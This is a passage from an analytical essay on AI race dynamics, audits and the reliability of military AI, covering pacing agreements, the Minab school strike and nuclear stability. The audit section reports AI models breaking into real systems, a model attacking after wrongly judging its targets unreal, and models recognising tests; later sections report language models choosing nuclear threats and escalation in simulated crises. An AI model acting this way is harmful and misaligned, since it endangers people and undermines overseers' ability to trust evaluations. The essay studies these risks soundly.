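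No amount of transparency helps if the rival has less than about a 5% chance of being rational. If alignment research lowers the hazard from 1 to 0.6, that threshold rises to 13%, so here too safer technology requires more trust in the rival's rationality.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the September paper on pacing, examines a third kind of delay, which arises because companies often use their best models internally before releasing them. If rivals see a model only when it is deployed, a firm that has promised to keep pace with safety can race in secret and build a lead before anyone responds. The table gives the longest delay at which pacing survives, using the paper's formula with a constant hazard, the same profit values as before and safety advancing at half of full speed. The delays are in months and assume that a racing firm needs a year to gain one unit of capability.

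| Hazard of running ahead of safety | Longest delay at which pacing survives |
|---|---|
| below 0.5 | none |
| 0.6 | about 1 month |
| 0.75 | about 3 months |
| 0.9 | about 7 months |
| 1 or more | any |

If firms in a pacing arrangement reveal their models after three months, an alignment advance that cuts the hazard from 0.9 to 0.6 would therefore end the arrangement unless they shortened the delay to one month. Faster growth in safety knowledge would let them wait longer. At a hazard of 0.6, raising the speed of safety from 0.5 to 0.6 extends the permissible delay from one month to over three. Racing remains an equilibrium whatever the delay, so prompt disclosure makes pacing possible but does not guarantee it.

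### Capability, restraint and safety

The results conflict less once we consider what rivals observe and whether they can respond. In the models by Armstrong and Emery-Xu and their co-authors, each side chooses its precautions once, so knowing a rival's capability can only help it judge whether taking fewer precautions is likely to benefit it. In Fudenberg and Koh's two models, rivals can react, so they can use information to check whether the other side is keeping its word. Firms in the September paper observe capability, as in the earlier race models, but they observe it repeatedly and compare it with an agreed pace. Information that could tempt a firm to take fewer precautions in the earlier models therefore helps it check a rival's compliance in this one.

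Capability information is therefore most useful to rivals who have a bargain to enforce. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, find something similar using the model by Armstrong and colleagues. They let firms pledge part of any enormous profits to good causes, which makes losing less bad. When capabilities are public, firms are often willing to accept a wider range of pledges. With two teams and a maximum capability of 2, a pledge that halved enmity from 1 to 0.5 would lower the risk under public information from 42% to 23%.

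None of these models lets a rival observe how safe the other's system is. In practice, safety is also harder to observe than large training runs or capabilities. Rivals can look for the enormous data centre that a large training run needs, and anyone can measure what a released system can do. But alignment concerns how a system will behave in situations nobody has tried yet, including those where it has no reason to suspect a test.

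This favours agreements about speed, which rivals can check, over agreements to build only aligned systems. But a speed limit protects rivals only if systems developed at that pace are safe. If they wrongly believe the pace is safe, the agreement could fail even if both sides keep to it. An inspector could help by reporting only whether each developer is within the limit, so that rivals can confirm compliance without learning that they are almost level.

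### Signals a rival could believe

A signal is credible if a developer with an unsafe system could not send it, or would lose too much by sending it. A company's own assurance is not credible in this sense, because a company that wrongly believed its system was safe would give the same assurance. An owner who puts AI in charge of its own power stations or banks would suffer heavy losses if the AI failed, but taking that risk also proves only that the owner trusts the system.

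Outside audits are stronger, partly because preparing for one can lead a developer to find problems it had missed. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. In August, before METR had reported anything, Anthropic found a fourth while gathering material for METR, in transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a further search of about 481 million transcripts that found no other case as serious. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* also names METR as an example of an evaluator inside a company who could shorten the delay before rivals learn of a new model.

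Audits are better at exposing false confidence in a model's alignment than at proving that the model is aligned. An attack on a real developer is evidence of misalignment, but a model that behaves well may have recognized the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often concluded from faulty reasoning that its targets were not real people. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated. A developer that accepted this rule could no longer dismiss bad results because the model thought it was in a simulation, which would make the developer's good results somewhat more believable.

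A foreign government also has to trust the auditor. Beijing has little reason to rely on an American non-profit that depends on American companies for access, or on an agency of a close American ally. Inspectors from both countries would be more convincing, but they would learn secrets while inspecting.

Companies can also test one another's models. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's released models and published the results. A competitor has a commercial reason to look hard for faults, and it can use tests that the developer has never seen and so could not have trained for. The same motive could lead it to exaggerate, or both companies might go easy on each other to protect the industry. Tests of released models also reveal little about the more capable ones that a company keeps to itself. American and Chinese companies could start by testing each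 other's released models, since neither side would have to open its laboratories, though this would catch careless developers more reliably than deceptive ones.

A company that visibly holds back gives something up, so a rival has more reason to believe its restraint is real. OpenAI's September pause became public within days, a short time compared with the delays that end cooperation in these models. But the pause was short and OpenAI could end it at any time, whereas a firm that stops in *Racing to Ruin* stops permanently. Outsiders may also be unable to tell whether a company paused for safety or because of a technical fault or a chip shortage.

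Better alignment removes the reason for a safety pause, and with it the signal a pause would send, just when the laggard begins to fear that the leader's system works. A leader that trusted its system and still held back would be giving up an advantage it was confident it could use. That could reassure the laggard, if the laggard could see that the restraint was voluntary and expected it to continue.

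## Whether dependable military AI makes crises safer

In a military crisis, a government may have only minutes to decide, and it has to use the AI systems its forces already have. More reliable systems could make crises safer because they raise fewer false alarms, misidentify fewer targets and start fewer fights that nobody ordered. They could also make crises more dangerous, because commanders who trust them act sooner, believe in attack plans they would otherwise doubt, and leave more decisions to the systems.

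### Fewer errors but more decisions

In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) notes that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it. A reliable machine prevents such an accident only if people trust it, but if they trust it too readily, they won't catch the errors it still makes.

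The average number of mistaken attacks in a crisis is

*N* × *f* × *m*

where *N* is the number of decisions a system helps to make, *f* is the share it gets wrong and *m* is the share of its errors that people miss. With 100 decisions, an error rate of 1% and people who miss one error in ten, the average is 0.1. If engineers make the system ten times as reliable and nothing else changes, it falls to 0.01. But if commanders respond by using the system for ten times as many targets, and now miss half of its errors, it rises to 0.5. This is risk compensation in a military setting. The improvement still helps as long as *N* × *m* grows less than tenfold.

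Many people in the field expect a response of this kind. The senior national security experts interviewed for OpenAI in *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) warned that AI could shorten the time for decisions, make war politically easier and make "riskless warfare" seem normal. One of them, the former navy secretary Richard Danzig, thought the effect of AI would depend mostly on how well militaries absorb it. If he is right, both the safety gain and the response to it may come years after the technology.

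### Doubtful warheads and the first strike

Fetter (1992), in *Reasons for Nuclear Testing*, reports that some supporters of a ban on nuclear testing thought it would improve crisis stability. Without tests, they argued, each side would slowly lose confidence in its own warheads, so nobody could be sure that a first strike would work. A first strike has to destroy nearly all of the enemy's weapons, which requires nearly all of the attacker's weapons to work, while retaliation can succeed with a handful of working weapons.

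Suppose that one side attacks 100 missile silos with one weapon per silo, that the weapons fail independently, and that any surviving missile is as reliable as the attacker's weapons.

| | 90% reliability | 99% reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of missiles that survive | 10 | 1 |
| Chance that none survives | 1 in 38,000 | 37% |
| Chance that at most two survive | 0.2% | 92% |
| Average number of missiles that hit back | 9 | 1 |

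Raising reliability from 90% to 99% turns a hopeless attack into one that a reckless government might consider. Even at 99%, there is a 63% chance that at least one missile survives, and one may be enough to destroy a city. The improvement does little for retaliation, since nine out of ten surviving missiles would have worked anyway.

An attacker can make up for unreliable weapons by using more of them. Hafemeister, in *How Much Warhead Reliability Is Enough for a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*, gives the chance of destroying a target with *n* independent weapons of reliability *R* as

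1 − (1 − *R*)^*n*

Two weapons with 90% reliability are therefore as dependable as one with 99%. Owens (1987), in *U.S. Nuclear Testing*, expected military planners to respond to doubts about reliability by assigning more warheads to each target and building bigger ones. Such doubts would then improve crisis stability but weaken arms-race stability. Assigning more warheads to each target requires spares, however, and Hafemeister notes that an attacker may not have enough of them for a pre-emptive strike on a large force. He concludes that the very high reliability the Pentagon demands matters only for such a strike.

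Owens also cites testimony by Donald Kerr, a former Energy Department official, that beyond a certain point decaying stockpiles favour the attacker, who has less to fear from retaliation. In the example, that point is 50% reliability. If both sides' weapons have reliability *r*, the defender can retaliate with an average of 100 × (1 − *r*) × *r* working missiles. This number rises from 9 to 25 as reliability falls from 90% to 50%, then declines. Hafemeister quotes an expected failure rate of 1–2% for American warheads, so the danger Kerr described was remote. An attacker with very unreliable weapons would also destroy few missiles by striking first.

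The assumption that weapons fail independently is harder to defend. At a 1987 meeting recorded in *Why the U.S. Must Test Nuclear Weapons* (Hackett, 1987), Manfred Hamm of Georgetown University recalled that the warheads of two American missiles, the Little John and the Sergeant, had turned out to be essentially duds. If there is a 10% chance that a design flaw disables every weapon, and the weapons otherwise always work, each weapon is still 90% reliable. But the chance of destroying all 100 silos is 90%, rather than the 1 in 38,000 it would be if failures were independent. The attacker still has to fear the 10% chance that the whole enemy force survives.

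Frank Gaffney, a Pentagon official at the same meeting, objected that the United States needed reliable weapons more than the Soviet Union did. The United States relied on its nuclear weapons to deter larger Soviet conventional forces from invading Western Europe, while the Soviet Union faced no comparable threat. Doubts on both sides about whether their weapons would work would therefore have hurt the United States more.

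Fetter objects on political grounds. He grants that the argument for doubt may be sound in theory but thinks leaders are unlikely to accept that it is better to believe their own weapons are unreliable. He also separates reliability, which is how well the weapons work, from confidence, which is how well those responsible for them believe they work. Deterrence depends on confidence, which can come to differ greatly from reliability when nobody tests the weapons.

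The argument also applies to AI when an attack requires a system to succeed many times in a row, such as by finding every mobile missile launcher in a country. Copies of one AI model share the same training and are likely to share the same blind spots, so they will tend to fail together, more like the duds than the independent weapons in the table. Doubt about AI therefore discourages an attack less than the simple calculation implies.

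AI systems can also be tested far more often than nuclear warheads. According to Hafemeister, ten successful nuclear tests in a row would still leave about a 30% chance that a warhead's reliability is below 90%. Showing with 95% confidence that reliability is at least 99% would take about 300 straight successes. Nobody could explode that many warheads of one type, but a military can run an AI system through thousands of simulated attacks. This may give planners more confidence than they ever had in warheads, although the simulations include only the decoys and tactics that the planners thought of.

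### Whether officers trust machines too much

People who work with automated advice may follow it when it is wrong or ignore it when it is right, as the crew of the Vincennes did. Psychologists call the first mistake automation bias and the second algorithm aversion.

Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. Each cadet looked at ten aircraft for 7 or 10 seconds and decided from the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, the cadet then received an opinion from an AI system or a human analyst and could change the answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or younger from an earlier survey in nine countries.

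Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of the easier rounds in which they received it, compared with 9.0% for the public. In the rounds in which the AI was wrong, the rates were about 8% and 18% after adjusting for differences such as age and skill at the task. Kahn and colleagues think that military education and training with AI may explain the gap, though they did not test this. The cadets also did much better in practice rounds, answering 77% correctly compared with the public's 52%.

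In both groups, people failed to switch to a correct answer in about 45% of the easier rounds. Kahn and colleagues take this as evidence that distrust is far more common than excessive trust. But judging by the number of rounds they analysed, the figure seems to include people whose first answer already agreed with the AI. If so, it greatly overstates how often people rejected good advice.

Another result is more directly relevant to crises. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told that testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was a machine or a person made almost no difference. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, which it usually would be outside the laboratory. In the experiment, however, the researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so advice from a supposedly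 well-tested adviser was no more likely to be correct. A reputation for reliability made cadets nearly twice as likely to change their answers, which could make those answers better or worse.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes the earlier survey, which gave the same task to 9,000 adults. Their errors followed a pattern like the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are the most overconfident. Officers who have taken a short course on AI may therefore need more supervision than those who have had no training in it.

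Neither study tested people who had received good advice from an AI system for months. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. If that applies here, *m* in the formula above would rise as *f* falls. The cadets' low error rates are encouraging, but they come from a 12-minute survey with no lives at stake, taken by students who have not yet held command.

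### Language models in simulated crises

Armed forces have begun to use language models to summarize intelligence and draft options. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but a model can still influence which options those people see.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight American and Chinese models 151 scenarios written by international relations specialists. In 76 of them, a nuclear-armed state had to choose between no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, and the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which state the model was advising and sometimes added sentences about a threat to that state's survival and a possible nuclear strike. They gave each model every version five times, with the options in random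 order, and collected about 380,000 answers.

The models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers. ERNIE, made by the Chinese company Baidu, had the lowest share, and GLM, another Chinese model, had the highest. Nearly all of GLM's nuclear choices were threats. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when they advised North Korea. The added sentences made three models more likely to choose nuclear options. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation questions.

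That inconsistency is a failure of reliability, and engineers could reduce it, for example by sampling many answers and using the most common one. But that would leave any bias towards nuclear threats in place, and Jensen and colleagues provide no correct answers to measure such a bias against.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through whole crises in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action from an escalation ladder that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. With a small probability, the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more violent one to represent a technical failure or a disobeyed order. Only the side whose choice was replaced knew that the action was an accident.

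Such accidents occurred in 86% of the games, and three games reached all-out nuclear war:

| Model | What it chose | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | a final nuclear warning | an accident turned it into all-out war |
| GPT-5.2 | an expanded nuclear campaign | an accident turned it into all-out war |
| Gemini 3 Flash | all-out nuclear war | all-out war, as chosen |

Perfectly reliable execution would have kept two of the three wars from starting when they did. But GPT-5.2 had already decided on a nuclear campaign in one of those games, and in the other it was one step from the top of the escalation ladder. In the third, the system carried out exactly what the model leading the state had chosen, so better reliability could not have prevented the war.

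GPT-5.2's behavior also shows how hard it is to certify such a system. It used tactical nuclear weapons in only 17% of games without a deadline but in every game with one, so a military that had tested it only without deadlines would have judged it cautious.

No model made a concession in any game, even when losing. After one side took a nuclear step, the other backed down only 25% of the time. When two copies of Claude played each other, each rated the other's word as highly credible, yet they reached nuclear use by the fourth turn. Payne concludes that credibility can speed up a conflict, but this conclusion rests on one game between those copies, and two copies of GPT-5.2 with similarly high credibility played on for 40 turns.

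*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an older wargame that produced a similar pattern, in which models chose from 27 options over a simulated 14-day crisis. All of them escalated at first, none de-escalated over the course of a simulation, and nobody could predict when the jumps in escalation would come.

The stakes in these games are invented, and the models are older than the best ones of December 2026. No government has said it would let a model choose between war and peace. The games are most useful for distinguishing two problems that both look like dangerous AI. A system that malfunctions needs to be more reliable, but greater reliability makes a system more dangerous if it faithfully pursues an escalatory aim, whether that aim came from its training or its commander.

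### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States used AI-assisted targeting on a large scale in the 2026 war against Iran. Its military's Maven Smart System uses AI to help identify targets from many sources of data. Kahn and colleagues report that before the war, 20 people using Maven had matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the Iran war, Maven reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

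On February 28, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in the southern town of Minab. Death counts vary, but a UN mission reported 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), and Bloomberg reported that at least 123 of the dead were children.

The cause is less certain because the Pentagon has not published its inquiry. In July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported that lawmakers were demanding the findings (*Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). That month, CNN reported that the military had delayed an intelligence review of the strike (cited in The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). The findings were still secret on November 26, according to Newsweek.

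The most detailed account comes from Bloomberg, which spoke to officials involved in the inquiry. The officials blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and excessive reliance on AI, according to Erfan's summary in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026). EconoTimes also cites Bloomberg as reporting that Maven had recommended the school as a target.

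Others put less weight on AI. The legal analysis *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, March 2026) treats the strike as a failure of intelligence. Palantir, which supplies Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, September 2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a person made the final decision. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time, but Dario Amodei said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played (*Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, The Next Web, June 2026).

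These accounts are compatible. If an old record listed the school as a military building, software that ranked it as a target may have worked as specified, and a person may have approved the target in the little time available. A more accurate ranking method would not have helped unless it also checked the record's age. In Livingstone (2026), *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, a Ukrainian drone developer calls this a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

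A process that wrongly selects one target in 1,000 would be very accurate by the standards of earlier wars, but at Maven's speed it would select a wrong target every day. Without the inquiry, nobody outside the Pentagon can tell whether a slower process would have caught the mistake in this case.

The American military responded by tightening its targeting procedures and using more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). The AI checks could prevent another school strike like the one in Minab, since a machine can compare every target with recent images when people don't have time to. They could also make commanders comfortable with choosing targets at the same pace or faster.

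The Minab strike is evidence about over-reliance on AI, but it happened in a war that had already begun, so it does not show that such an error can start one. A similar strike during a standoff between nuclear powers could look like a deliberate massacre, and the attacker might need months to establish what had happened.

### Which uses become safer and which more tempting

Reliability helps most in systems that warn leaders of an attack. Suppose that on one night of a crisis, leaders see a 1% chance of a nuclear attack. Their warning system would detect 95% of attacks but raises a false alarm on 5% of nights without one. After an alarm, the chance that an attack is under way is only 16%. If engineers reduce false alarms to 0.1% of nights, that chance rises to 91%. Leaders will be more willing to fire after an alarm, but there will be 50 times fewer false alarms. The danger of a mistaken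 launch falls unless leaders become more than 50 times as willing to fire, for instance by firing after over 50% of alarms instead of 1%. Leaders whose forces can survive an attack don't need to go that far, because they can wait for the first explosion.

Dependable communications make it easier to wait, because a president who is sure that orders will reach the surviving forces does not have to send them early. Safeguards against unauthorized use, such as the coded locks on nuclear weapons, also make crises safer without making an attack more effective, as long as they do not block an authorized launch. Anything that weakens confidence that weapons are available for such a launch could be destabilizing, according to an essay from West Point's Modern War Institute.

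Automatic retaliation is harder to judge. Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a partly automated Soviet system for ordering a nuclear response if an attack cuts off the leadership, and some American analysts want an AI version. If such a system worked perfectly, it would discourage a first strike by making retaliation certain. But if it mistook an earthquake or a cyberattack for a nuclear attack even once, people might be unable to stop it. The Stanford scholar Herbert Lin points out that governments have not made clear whether their promises of human control cover the warning data that such decisions depend on.

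Counterforce targeting, which means attacking the enemy's nuclear weapons before they can be used, becomes more tempting as it becomes more reliable. Submarines are the best-hidden weapons, and a country may have only a few at sea. An attacker that can find each of ten submarines with 90% reliability has a 35% chance of finding them all. At 99%, it has a 90% chance. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold. A country that feared its submarines could be found might put its forces on hair-trigger alert even if its rival had no plan to attack.

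AI can also help forces hide. The Modern War Institute essay describes fake images inserted into a satellite feed and underwater drones that imitate a submarine. A tracking system that scored 99% against last year's decoys may do much worse against this year's, and neither side can be sure which is ahead. The essay predicts that this uncertainty will encourage arms racing and aggressive spying but weaken the temptation to strike first. Advocates of a test ban hoped that doubts about whether warheads would work would likewise discourage a first strike.

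Greater reliability makes autonomous attack more tempting. A government that sends machines already avoids casualties among its own forces. If the machines also stop making embarrassing mistakes, it has one less reason to hesitate before a small strike. Each strike may be more precise than one carried out by humans, but two such forces facing each other could exchange many strikes before either government understood what was happening. Defensive uses, such as shooting down missiles aimed at a ship, are less worrying because they start only after the other side has fired.

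A military cannot easily improve only the safer uses of AI. Software that tells an airliner from a bomber can also learn to tell a missile launcher from a decoy. Nuclear powers could instead limit what they do to each other's systems. The Modern War Institute essay suggests that they might agree not to tamper with AI connected to nuclear forces, since false data could break its alignment. But a submarine also uses false data to hide from an AI that is hunting it. To protect both warning systems and hidden weapons, an agreement would have to forbid each side from deceiving its rival's warning systems but let it deceive the systems that search for its weapons.
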